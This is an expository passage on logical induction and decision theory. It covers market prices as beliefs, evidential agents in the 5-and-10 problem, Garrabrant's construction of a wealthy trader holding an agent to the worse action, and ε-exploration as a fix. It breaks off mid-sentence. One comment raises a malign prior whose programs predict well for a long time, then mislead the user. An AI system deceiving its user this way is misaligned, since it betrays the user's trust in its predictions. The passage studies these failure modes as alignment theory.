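# Logical-induction market prices as a basis for decisions, and how a wealthy trader can manipulate them

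## Beliefs as market prices, and an agent that acts on them

A logical inductor is a reasoner that treats its probabilities for mathematical statements as prices at which simple programs can buy and sell shares in those statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the idea and proved that a computable procedure can meet the definition. It may not be safe for an agent to act on these prices, because its choice settles some of the bets in the market and leaves others unsettled.

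Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If S is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and a consequence must be at least as probable as its premise. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of S as of 1 + 1 = 2, or equally sure that S is false if it is false, even without having computed any digits. For someone who has not done the computation, a probability of one in ten would be more sensible.

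The usual defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a limited reasoner can't be expected to avoid every Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker can make one just by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Logical induction keeps the betting argument but limits the bookmaker's computing time.

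### The market and the criterion

The facts come from a deductive process, a growing series of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, .... For example, D_n could be the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Suppose S is true and its proof appears on day 40.

On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price P_n(S) for every sentence S. A share in S is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The reasoner must buy and sell at the prices it publishes.

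A trader is a program that outputs, for each day, a rule for how many shares to buy or sell given the prices up to and including that day. It has no aims of its own. The rule must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price can cause only a small change in the order. Without this requirement, a trader could take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, buy it below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so that no price would stop it from trading. A continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write down its rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

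Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value a trader's holdings before the facts are known. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. The worlds still in play on day n are those that make everything in D_n true and follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They don't have to be consistent in any deeper sense, because a limited reasoner could not check that, so for a long time a world in play may make the digit both a 7 and a 4. Some of the worlds in play make S true and others make it false through day 39, but all of them make it true from day 40 on.

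Suppose the price of S stays at 10 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. By day 39 it has spent $3.90. It has lost that sum in the worlds where S is false, and is $35.10 ahead in the worlds where S is true. On day 40 the worlds where S is false drop out. The trader's holdings are then worth a net $36 in every remaining world, and each later day's purchase adds another 90 cents. The trader never risked losing more than $3.90, and its gains have no limit. A trader exploits the market when the net value of its holdings, over all days and all worlds in play on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

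A trader must meet both halves of the definition to exploit the market. If the axioms could neither prove nor refute S, the same purchases would not qualify, because a world in which S is false would never be ruled out and the possible loss would grow by 10 cents a day without limit. A trader can also exploit prices without any view about which sentences are true. Suppose the market sells "the digit is even" at 40 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50. One share of each costs 90 cents in total, and once the deductive process has established that one of the two holds, the pair is worth at least a dollar in every remaining world.

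A sequence of price lists is a logical inductor over a given deductive process if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm adds up the orders of an ever longer list of traders, each under a budget, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Such prices exist because the orders depend continuously on the prices. The combined gain over all days stays below one dollar, and the traders are combined so that if any one of them could exploit the prices, the combination could too.

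### Guarantees in the limit

Most proofs about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit them. The simplest example is the proof that prices converge. If the price of a sentence swung forever between, say, 30 and 40 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. Logical inductors can't be exploited this way, so the price of every sentence converges to a limit.

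The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every provable sentence converges to 1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to 0. If two sentences provably exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Together, the limits form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to complete the axioms. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

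A reasoner could be coherent in this sense and still learn nothing about a sentence until its proof arrives. Logical inductors learn sooner, by a theorem called provability induction. Suppose a fast program can write out a list of sentences, one for each day, all of them provable. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof will not appear for another million days. If the sentences are all refutable, the price approaches 0. If the pattern of true and false sentences looks random to every efficient test, as it presumably does for claims about remote digits of π, the price approaches the fraction of them that are true. The price of "this digit is a 7" therefore approaches about 10 cents while the digit is still too remote to compute.

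Calibration is guaranteed only under certain conditions. Take a list of sentences, each of which the axioms decide, and pick out the days on which the price was near 80%. If there are infinitely many such days, and the share of true sentences among them tends to a limit, that limit is also near 80%. But the share may not tend to a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π determines the truth of a whole cluster. A reasonable price for each sentence is 50 cents, but the running share of true sentences swings up and down forever, and on most days the reasoner looks badly calibrated. A stronger result holds if a fast program can find out how the earlier sentences turned out before the reasoner must price the next one. The average error then goes to zero. An agent gets this kind of feedback about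 the actions it takes, but it gets none about other actions unless it sometimes takes them to explore.

These results don't guarantee anything about prices on a particular day. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because the reasoner loses only a finite amount over finitely many bad days. No one can compute in advance how long provable sentences will take to get high prices, because a computable bound on that time would yield a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore present their algorithm as a theoretical model, not as something to run.

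### Beliefs about one's own computations

Logical uncertainty is attractive for decision theory because it lets an agent be unsure of its own action while it deliberates. If the agent is a computer program, its action is the program's output, so "this program outputs 10" is a mathematical sentence like S. A logically omniscient reasoner would already know the output, so it would give probability 1 to the action it is going to take and 0 to every alternative. It then could not sensibly ask what would follow from the alternatives.

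This uncertainty can lead to paradox, because the action depends on the prices of sentences about that same action. Logical inductors handle such self-reference fairly well. Suppose the nth sentence in a list is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A price clearly below 80 cents would make the sentence true and its shares underpriced, whereas a price clearly above 80 cents would make the shares worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents and eventually gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. They also prove that a logical inductor learns its own prices. In the limit, it correctly determines whether today's price of a sentence lies in a given range, except when the price is within a shrinking margin of the range's edge. Its current expectations also come to agree with what it expects its later expectations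 to be.

To use such beliefs in a decision one needs prices under a supposition. The conditional price of φ given ψ is a ratio:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ ∧ ψ) / P_n(ψ),

where φ ∧ ψ is the sentence "φ and ψ". In the example, let O be the sentence that the digit is odd, at 50 cents. "S and O" costs 10 cents, as S does, since 7 is odd. The conditional price of S given O is then 0.10/0.50, or 20 cents, which is right for one odd digit out of five.

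The ratio corresponds to a bet that a trader can place. Suppose the trader buys one share of "S and O" for 10 cents and sells a fifth of a share of O, also for 10 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing. If the digit is even, both shares are worth nothing. If it is a 7, the trader gains 80 cents, and if it is any other odd digit, the trader loses 20. The combined trade is a conditional contract on S at 20 cents, which is void if O is false.

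Because early prices can be incoherent, the definition caps the ratio at 1. An early market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200% without the cap. When the price of ψ is zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 by convention. This is harmless in their theorems, but an agent that applied it literally would assign the highest possible utility to an action priced at zero.

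They also prove that the conditional prices for a fixed ψ form a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. If ψ is true, or if the axioms leave it open, all the guarantees carry over. If the deductive process refutes ψ, the guarantees become empty. After the refutation, no world makes both ψ and the theorems true, so there is none in which a trader's holdings could grow without limit, and any prices satisfy the criterion. An agent that considers an action it will not take is supposing a refutable sentence of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to questions about impossible suppositions as something a good reasoner should provide, but say it is unclear how far their own theory does so.

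The remaining ingredient is an expectation. For a quantity X that provably lies between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is an average of n prices:

E_n(X) = [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)] / n.

Let X be the digit of π divided by 10, let n be 10, and suppose the market's prices make all ten digits equally likely. The ten prices then run from 0.9 down to 0 in steps of 0.1, and their average is 0.45, the mean of X. A conditional expectation is the same average taken over conditional prices. Given that the digit is odd, that average is 0.5.

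### From prices to choices

Evidential decision theory is one of two standard accounts of how an agent should use probabilities to choose. It recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. The agent treats the action like any other evidence, supposing it has learned that it takes the action and working out how good it would then expect the world to be.

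Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. It holds fixed everything the action does not cause, even things the action would be evidence about. The two theories recommend the same action for most everyday choices.

Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Conditional on taking only the opaque box, the agent expects $990,000, and conditional on taking both, it expects $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends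 taking both, because the contents are already fixed and, whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more.

Logical induction favours neither theory, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs is not a decision-making algorithm. But the evidential rule uses conditional prices, so the simplest agent is an evidential one. It faces a new decision each day. A_n is its action on day n, and U_n is the resulting utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent computes the day's prices, works out E_n(U_n | A_n = a) for every available action a, and takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Since A_n is the output of a program that consults P_n, the sentence "A_n = a" refers indirectly to its own price, but the market can handle this kind of self-reference.

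The standard test for such an agent is the 5-and-10 problem, in which it must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. If A_n is the amount it takes, its utility is U_n = A_n/10, which is scaled to stay between 0 and 1. Taking the 5 is therefore worth 0.5, and taking the 10 is worth 1. The agent knows this rule and should take the 10.

The problem first arises for an agent that reasons only by proof. In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if it takes the 10, its utility is 0" is true, and so is "if it takes the 10, its utility is 1". If the agent proved the first statement and treated it as a forecast, it would have a reason to take the 5, the bad choice that makes the statement true.

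Probabilities seem to remove the difficulty, because a conditional price is not the price of an "if, then" sentence. And the market does learn the payoff rule. The sentences "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" are provably equivalent every day, and from this it follows that the difference between their prices tends to zero. The agent, however, acts on a ratio. Write p_n for the price of "A_n = 10" and d_n for the amount by which the price of the longer sentence falls short of it. The conditional price of getting utility 1, given that the agent takes the 10, is then

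(p_n − d_n) / p_n = 1 − d_n/p_n.

If p_n stays above some fixed positive number, the conditional price tends to 1 and the agent eventually takes the 10. If p_n shrinks along with d_n, the conditional price can be anything. For example, if "A_n = 10" is priced at a tenth of a cent and the longer sentence at three hundredths of a cent, the conditional price is only 0.3, even though the two prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent, a gap that may well occur in an inductor's prices on day n. If the agent takes the 5 every day, p_n does shrink, because "A_n = 10" is then refutable every day and its price tends to zero by provability induction. The agent's bad choice therefore keeps p_n from staying above a fixed positive number, which is the condition under which the market's pricing of the payoff rule would have corrected that choice.

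## How one wealthy trader can hold the agent to the worse action

The market can leave the 10 mispriced for as long as the agent keeps taking the 5. But something has to produce the wrong price, and other traders have to be unable to correct it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a market in which a single rich trader causes both. The agent takes the 5 every day, and the trader never loses money on its error. The example relies on how the 2016 algorithm turns its traders' wealth into prices.

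### From wealth to prices

The algorithm in "Logical Induction" gives every trader a budget of b dollars. Each day, for every world not yet ruled out, it calculates what the trader has left, which is b plus the net value in that world of all the trader's past trades. If the day's order could lose more than that in some world, the algorithm shrinks the order just enough that the loss can't exceed what the trader has left in any world, and it ignores the trader from the next day on. A trader that never reaches its limit trades exactly as its rule prescribes.

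A trader's wealth is the amount it can still afford to lose, so successful bets let it place larger orders. Suppose a trader with a budget of $2 spends $1.50 on 15 shares of the sentence S, at 10 cents each. In the worlds where S is false, it has 50 cents left. If it then places an order that could lose $1 in one of those worlds, the algorithm halves the order. But if S is proved before the trader places that order, those worlds are ruled out, the shares are worth $15, and the trader has $15.50 to stake.

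The algorithm then adds the traders together. It works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, and trader number k joins on day k. Each trader runs in many copies, one for every whole-dollar budget, and the copy with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b):

combined order on day n = Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k under budget b).

A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars before weighting, so all the copies of trader k together can lose at most

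Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2^(1−k) dollars.

The first trader on the list starts with $1, the second with 50 cents, the third with 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. The first trader therefore starts with half of the market's wealth just because it comes first.

The proof that the algorithm works doesn't depend on these particular weights. It requires that every trader have some positive weight and that the combined possible loss be finite. If some trader could make unbounded gains, a fixed fraction of those gains would still be unbounded after subtracting the others' losses, which total at most $2. The order of the list is also arbitrary, and the same trader may appear on it more than once. A trader that fills the first seven places has 127/128 of the wealth, or a little over 99%.

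To set the day's prices, the algorithm looks for a list of prices that the traders' combined order would leave unchanged under a simple adjustment rule. Each sentence's price rises by the number of shares the order would buy, or falls by the number it would sell, but stays between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the orders are continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a solid cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was, so the adjustment leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the traders together buy only shares priced at $1 and sell only shares priced at $0, so they can't make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to this ideal to keep the traders' possible combined gain on day n below 2^(−n) dollars.

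Whenever an ideal price lies strictly between zero and $1, the traders' buying and selling must cancel out. This is why wealth matters. Suppose one trader sells a share at any price above zero and another buys it at any price below $1, and each stakes everything it has. At a price of p, the seller can lose 1 − p on each share and the buyer can lose p. A seller with wealth W can therefore sell W/(1 − p) shares, while a buyer with wealth w can buy w/p. The two quantities are equal when

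p = w / (W + w).

If the seller has 99% of the wealth, the price is 1 cent. The buyer gets many shares for its money at that price, but the seller can supply them all.

### A bet that costs nothing if the agent declines

A trader that forces a bad price on an ordinary share will eventually lose money. If the seller in the last example is wrong, the share pays $1 and the seller loses everything. A trader can avoid this loss by using conditional contracts.

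Let ψ be the sentence "the agent takes the 10" and φ the sentence "its utility is 1", and let p be the conditional price of φ given ψ. As before, a trader can buy the contract at no initial cost by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling p shares of ψ, or take the other side by reversing both trades. The payoffs to each side are as follows.

| What the agent does and gets | Value of one share of "φ and ψ" | Value of p shares of ψ | Buyer's net result | Seller's net result |
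|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10, utility 1 | 1 | p | 1 − p | −(1 − p) |
| Takes the 10, utility below 1 | 0 | p | −p | p |
| Takes the 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The price p does not appear in the last row, so if the agent takes the 5, a trader that sold the contract at 1 cent does exactly as well as one that sold it at 99 cents.

### Garrabrant's construction

The agent in Garrabrant's example faces the 5-and-10 problem every day. It takes the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise it takes the 10, so it takes the better action even in a tie. Garrabrant argues that there is a logical inductor with which the agent's action converges to 5, so one cannot prove the desired result that it converges to 10 with every logical inductor.

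He takes a construction similar to the 2016 algorithm but gives most of the initial wealth to one trader, which can be called the manipulator, although it only follows a fixed rule. Every day it spends its wealth on conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of the 5 near 0.5, which is correct, and the expected utility of the 10 near 0, which is badly wrong. (Under the exact budget rule of 2016 it would have to keep back a sliver of its wealth, because the algorithm drops a trader for good once its losses reach its budget in any world in play.)

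An expected value on day n is an average of n prices, so the manipulator needs a contract for each price. On day 10, the contracts are on the sentences "U > 0", "U > 0.1" and so on up to "U > 0.9". If the agent takes the 5, its utility is 0.5, so the first five sentences are true and the other five are false. The manipulator buys contracts on the true ones until they cost nearly $1 and sells contracts on the false ones until they cost almost nothing, which gives an average of about 0.5. If the agent takes the 10, all ten sentences are true, but the manipulator still sells contracts on all of them until they cost almost nothing.

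The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The manipulator's contracts on the 5 pay out about what it paid for them, and its contracts on the 10 are void, so it roughly breaks even. It starts the next day about as rich as before and makes the same trades, and the agent takes the 5 again.

Other traders can bet that the 10 would have utility 1. They are right, but they have too little wealth to move the price much, and because their contracts are void too, they earn nothing to increase their bets the next day. They can't get rich on unrelated questions either. The algorithm allows all the traders together to gain less than $1 over all time, and the proof would still hold if this limit were a millionth of a dollar, so the others can win almost nothing unless the manipulator loses money.

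For the construction to work, Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out A_n and U_n in time for day n + 1. Until then, some worlds not yet ruled out are ones in which the agent took the 10 and got utility 1, and in those worlds the manipulator has lost nearly everything. The budget rule is based on the worst such world, so it would cut the manipulator's next order to almost nothing. The definition of a deductive process allows one that establishes each day's action by the next morning. If the process is slower, Garrabrant notes, the manipulator can use the same trick on a subsequence of days, far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next bet. The agent may then do better on the days in between, but it still takes the 5 infinitely often, so its action does not converge to 10.

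The same method could hold the agent to an even worse action. If a one-dollar note were also on offer, a rich trader could keep the agent on the 1 by forcing the expected utilities of both the 5 and the 10 below 0.1. Overpricing the 1 instead would be costly. If the market valued the 1 at 0.9, the agent would take it and get 0.1, the contracts would come due, and the trader would pay the difference every day. Underpricing an action can stop the agent from taking it, in which case the bets against it are never tested.

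### A toy market

This example uses a made-up market with two groups of traders. It is much simpler than a logical inductor, which makes the traders' wealth easier to follow. The market trades one contract, a bet that the 10 will have utility 1, which is void if the agent takes the 5. The 10 can only have utility 0 or 1, so the price of the contract is the conditional expected utility of the 10. The agent knows that the 5 has utility 0.5.

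Each trader divides its whole wealth between the two sides of the contract in proportion to its belief. If it gives the 10 a 0.1 chance of paying 1, it puts a tenth of its wealth on that outcome and nine tenths against it. With this betting rule, the price is the average belief of the traders, weighted by their wealth. The manipulator has 99% of the wealth and a belief of 0.1. The remaining traders have 1% and a belief of 0.9. The price is

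0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

The price of 0.108 is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the 5, the contract is void and everyone gets their stake back. The price is the same the next day, and will still be the same in ten thousand days.

The manipulator can succeed with much less wealth. If its share of the wealth is s, the price is 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s), or 0.9 − 0.8s, which is below 0.5 whenever s is greater than one half. The wealth can also be spread across several traders. If six of ten equally rich traders have a belief of 0.1 and the other four have a belief of 0.9, the price is 0.42 and the agent still stays with the worse action.

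Suppose something makes the agent take the 10 once, and the agent gets utility 1. This betting rule multiplies each trader's wealth by its belief and divides the result by the price, so the manipulator's share falls to 0.99 × 0.1/0.108, or about 0.917. Further settled bets would have the following effect.

| Times the agent has taken the 10 | Manipulator's share of the wealth | Price of the contract |
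|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.804 |

After three settled bets, the price is above 0.5 and the agent takes the 10 without being pushed. From then on the contract settles every day, and the manipulator's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. Even a manipulator that started with all but a millionth of the wealth would lose control after seven settled bets. The manipulator keeps control because no bets settle. This is why some proposed remedies force the agent to try each action occasionally, while others auction off the right to recommend an action, so that traders must pay to make a recommendation.

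### Why the prices still count as a logical inductor

Prices can be this wrong about the 10 and still satisfy the logical induction criterion, which only rules out prices that let an efficient trader make unbounded gains at bounded risk. A trader that buys the underpriced contract on the 10 gets its stake back every day and gains nothing, so it doesn't exploit the market. The criterion also doesn't require a trader with bad beliefs to lose money.

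The market's forecasts of what actually happens become accurate. The price of "A_n = 5" tends to 1, and the expected utility of the day tends to 0.5, which is what the agent gets. "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" is false every day, and its price tends to 0. Only the price conditional on A_n = 10 stays wrong, and checking past forecasts against results would not reveal the error, because the agent doesn't choose 10 and so produces no results to compare that price with.

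One bet against the wrong price makes money whether or not the agent takes the 10. "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" is provably equivalent to "A_n = 10", but the manipulator keeps the first sentence cheaper than the second. A trader could buy the cheaper sentence, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. This difference can't be greater than the price of "A_n = 10", which goes to zero. If that price falls faster than any efficient trader can scale up its orders, the total gains from this trade are finite, which the criterion permits, and the price ratio the agent acts on stays wrong.

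The theorem that conditional prices form a logical inductor gives no protection here. When ψ is consistent with the axioms, Garrabrant and colleagues use the conditional contract to turn any trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the ordinary prices. Because the conditional price is a ratio with the price of ψ in the denominator, they need the price of ψ to stay above some fixed positive number, which they can prove from the consistency of ψ.

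In Garrabrant's example, however, the deductive process refutes "A_n = 10" every day. The theorem doesn't constrain the price when the condition is refuted, so the manipulator's price of nearly 0 and the correct price of 1 are both consistent with it.

### The same trap in agents that use proofs

Garrabrant regards this as another form of a known problem with agents that reason by proof. Such an agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes action a, its utility is u", and takes the action with the highest utility it finds. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof about an action the agent doesn't take can mislead it.

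The misleading proof may exist. Let χ be the statement "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 0". If the agent found a proof of χ and a proof that the 5 has utility 0.5, it would take the 5 and not the 10, so χ would be true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so they prove that if χ has a proof, then χ is true. By Löb's theorem, when a system like Peano arithmetic proves this about a sentence, it also proves the sentence itself, so χ has a proof. If the agent's search reaches that proof before the straightforward proof that the 10 has utility 1, the agent takes the 5. Such a proof is called spurious, although every step is valid.

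In both settings, a low forecast for the 10 leads the agent to take the 5, so the forecast is never corrected. Because the agent doesn't take the 10, the proof-based forecast is trivially true and the market's bets on what would happen if it did are voided. The proof-based agent's bad forecast comes from a spurious proof that follows from the agent's own design by Löb's theorem, whereas the market's error depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders.

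The standard fix for proof-based agents is the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. A consistent agent that follows this rule can never prove in advance that it will reject the 10, so the argument that produces the spurious proof fails. Garrabrant treats forced exploration as the corresponding fix for a market.

### Objections and replies

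Commenters on Garrabrant's post raised several doubts about how much the example establishes. One pointed out that an idealised agent doesn't need the chicken rule if it has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether any given statement has a proof. On this view, ideal reasoning is sound, and the trouble comes from approximating it with limited computing power.

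The replies conceded that proofs can solve this particular 5-and-10 problem. A logical inductor would be enough if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and followed the rules of "and", "or" and "not" exactly on each day. The statement "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove, so such an inductor would give "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" exactly the same price as "A_n = 10". As long as that price was not zero, the ratio of the two prices would be 1, and the agent would take the 10.

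But the replies also explained that the 5-and-10 problem was only an illustration. Logical induction is supposed to help with decisions where the agent cannot prove, with the computing power it has, what an action would lead to, and must generalise from experience. Suppose the value of the ten-dollar note depended on a program that takes a year to run and has returned the favourable answer on every completed run. On the day of the decision there would be no proof that the 10 is better, and worlds in which it is worthless would not yet have been ruled out. Only experience could correct a manipulated price, and the agent would never get that experience. The problem therefore remains even though the concession rules out the original example, and a further comment in the exchange suggested that the harder cases would need new ideas.

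Another reader proposed that, when the agent faces a decision, the designer bring in new traders with enough money to keep the market's probability of every action above some ε. The reader hoped the manipulator would then lose its wealth. The reply was that the manipulator's contracts are void unless the agent takes the 10, so giving the 10 some probability in the market doesn't settle any of them.

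The proposal works badly whichever way the new traders bet. If they buy conditional contracts on the 10, those are also void when the agent takes the 5, so they gain nothing and the manipulator loses nothing. If they buy ordinary shares of "A_n = 10" to keep its price above ε, they lose their stake every day the agent takes the 5, so the designer would have to keep giving them money. If the price stayed above ε forever while the agent always took the 5, any trader that sold those shares could collect at least ε dollars a share every day, so the prices would no longer be a logical inductor. The manipulator can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

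The same reader asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is the basic difficulty or whether the agent could also fail in other ways. The commenter who replied did not settle this. Working out precisely how wealth moves in a logical inductor is hard, so people who study them often assume the worst case, a hostile trader rich enough to do damage. The commenter called it a difficult question whether problems found this way correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but expected that they do, partly because the universal prior may be malign. This prior covers all computer programs and favours short ones. The worry is that some of the programs it favours could predict well for a long time and then mislead the user when an important decision depends on them.

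The effect probably does not require a single dominant trader. In the toy market, any group that holds more than half of the wealth and shares the same low estimate of the 10 has the same effect, even if no member is rich or hostile. Similar worries apply to futarchy, a proposal to choose policies through conditional markets, where the traders are people and some may be very wealthy.

Garrabrant argues that one bad logical inductor exists, but does not estimate how common such inductors are. The 2016 algorithm's list contains every efficiently computable trader, so it always includes both a trader that pushes down the market's estimate of the value of taking the 10 and one that does the same for the 5. If the second were richer, the agent would take the 10 from the start, and bets on the 10 would keep being settled. With this decision rule, whether the agent gets the better note can depend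 on the order in which the traders are listed.

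## Forced exploration and its costs

If the agent occasionally took each note regardless of the prices, its choice would no longer depend on the order in which the traders are listed. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers this remedy, called ε-exploration, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Exploration corrects the price of the 10, but it makes the agent take actions it has good reason to avoid. It also shows what an action leads to only when nobody could have foreseen the action.

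### An agent that acts against its own predictions

In the 5-and-10 problem, the exploring agent goes through four rules each day and follows the first one that applies:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

Rules 3 and 4 define the original agent. Rules 1 and 2 make it take any action to which the market assigns a very low probability. They resemble the chicken rule, except that the trigger is a low price instead of a proof. A consistent proof-based agent never triggers the chicken rule, but the market agent has to take these unlikely actions repeatedly.

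Suppose the manipulator has arranged the prices so that rule 3 favours the 5. Then "A_n = 10" is true exactly when its own price is below ε. Garrabrant and colleagues analysed a self-referential sentence of this kind, with a threshold of 80 cents instead of ε. The price of "A_n = 10" therefore converges to ε, and the agent takes the 10 on about a fraction ε of days.

The agent doesn't need a coin or other source of randomness. In a 2020 talk, Garrabrant described the general method as predicting what you would do and then doing the opposite. An algorithm that goes left exactly when the price of its going left is below p will go left about a fraction p of the time. As with the clusters of sentences about π, the running fraction may not converge, and Garrabrant conceded that the algorithm may go left many times in a row.

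A more general design separates the decision to explore from the choice of what to try. It uses a sentence S_n that refers to its own price:

S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε.

The agent explores when S_n is true. It then takes the action it least expects itself to take, given that it is exploring. If one action came up less often than the others on exploring days, its conditional price would fall below theirs and the agent would take it next. Exploration is therefore shared out evenly, and in the long run each action has a frequency of at least ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of available actions. For two notes and ε = 0.01, that is one day in 200. (The same caution about convergence applies to this frequency.)

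No efficient program can predict S_n much better than by giving it probability ε. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent itself, because an agent that knew it was not about to explore could treat the day as a different case and ignore what exploration had taught it. If the agent tried the 10 only on every hundredth day, the price of "A_n = 10" would soon approach zero on all other days. The manipulator could then price the 10 correctly on the exploration days and misprice it on the other 99% of days without any risk.

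### How exploration drains the manipulator

Exploration is enough to solve the 5-and-10 problem and any other problem in which each action has the same utility every day and for every agent, and no two actions have equal utility. From some day on, an exploring agent takes the best action whenever it isn't exploring. This holds for every logical inductor, including those in which one trader starts with nearly all the wealth.

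The proof uses the ratio 1 − d_n/p_n, which is the conditional price of getting utility 1 given that the agent takes the 10. The gap d_n between the prices of the two equivalent sentences still tends to zero. Exploration keeps p_n, the price of "A_n = 10", from shrinking along with it, so d_n/p_n tends to zero and the conditional price tends to 1. Earlier, a gap of 0.07 cents gave a conditional price of 0.3 because "A_n = 10" cost only a tenth of a cent. If exploration holds that price at 1 cent, the same gap gives a conditional price of 0.93. To keep the conditional price at 0.3, the manipulator would have to hold the prices of two provably equivalent sentences 0.7 cents apart forever, and other traders could collect the difference every day.

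Once the errors in the estimated utilities are smaller than the differences between the true ones, the agent ranks the actions correctly. The theorem requires the true utilities to differ because arbitrarily small errors could keep reversing the order of two actions with equal utilities. It gives no bound on how long the agent will have to wait for a correct ranking.

In the toy market, the manipulator loses control after three settled successes of the 10. Each success divides the manipulator's odds, the ratio of its wealth to that of the other traders, by nine. The odds fall from 99 to 11, then to 1.2 and then to 0.14, and the manipulator loses control once they are below 1. If the agent explores the 10 with probability 0.01 a day, this takes 300 days on average. If exploration behaves like independent random draws, there is a 42% chance that the manipulator is still in control after 300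 days, and a 6% chance after 600.

Noisy payoffs slow this down further. Suppose the 10 pays 1 only 60% of the time and otherwise pays nothing, which is still better than a certain 0.5. A failure multiplies the manipulator's odds by nine, so the agent needs three more successes than failures. Reaching that lead for the first time takes 15 trials on average, or 1,500 days at ε = 0.01, and one more failure would put the manipulator back in control.

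### Exploring less and less

With a fixed ε, the agent makes the same proportion of bad choices forever. Exploring less over time would be better, provided the manipulator still runs out of money. The post *Density Zero Exploration* shows how to do this and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant.

Exploring with probability 2^(−n) on day n is too little. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent explores only once on average over all time, and a sufficiently rich trader can survive that. Probabilities of 1/n go to zero while their sum grows without limit, but they can still be too low because a trader can choose which days to act on. If the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the probabilities on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1.

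When prices trigger the exploration, traders may be able to prevent it altogether. In the comments on his talk, Garrabrant described three traders that do this to an agent with a threshold of 1/n. In his example, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The traders act only on days that are extremely far apart:

- A trader with almost all the money holds the estimated utility of going left at zero.
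- Another buys shares of "the agent goes left" to keep their price just above 1/n, so that the exploration rule doesn't apply.
- A third keeps the estimate for going right slightly above zero, so that the agent prefers it.

The agent never goes left on those days, and the bets against going left are void. The trader buying the shares loses about 1/n per share each time, but the chosen days are so sparse that these losses have a finite sum. If the threshold were a fixed ε, the trader would lose at least ε per share every time and eventually run out of money.

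The solution is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. Give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day belonging to X, add p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. The total over the days in X is then at least

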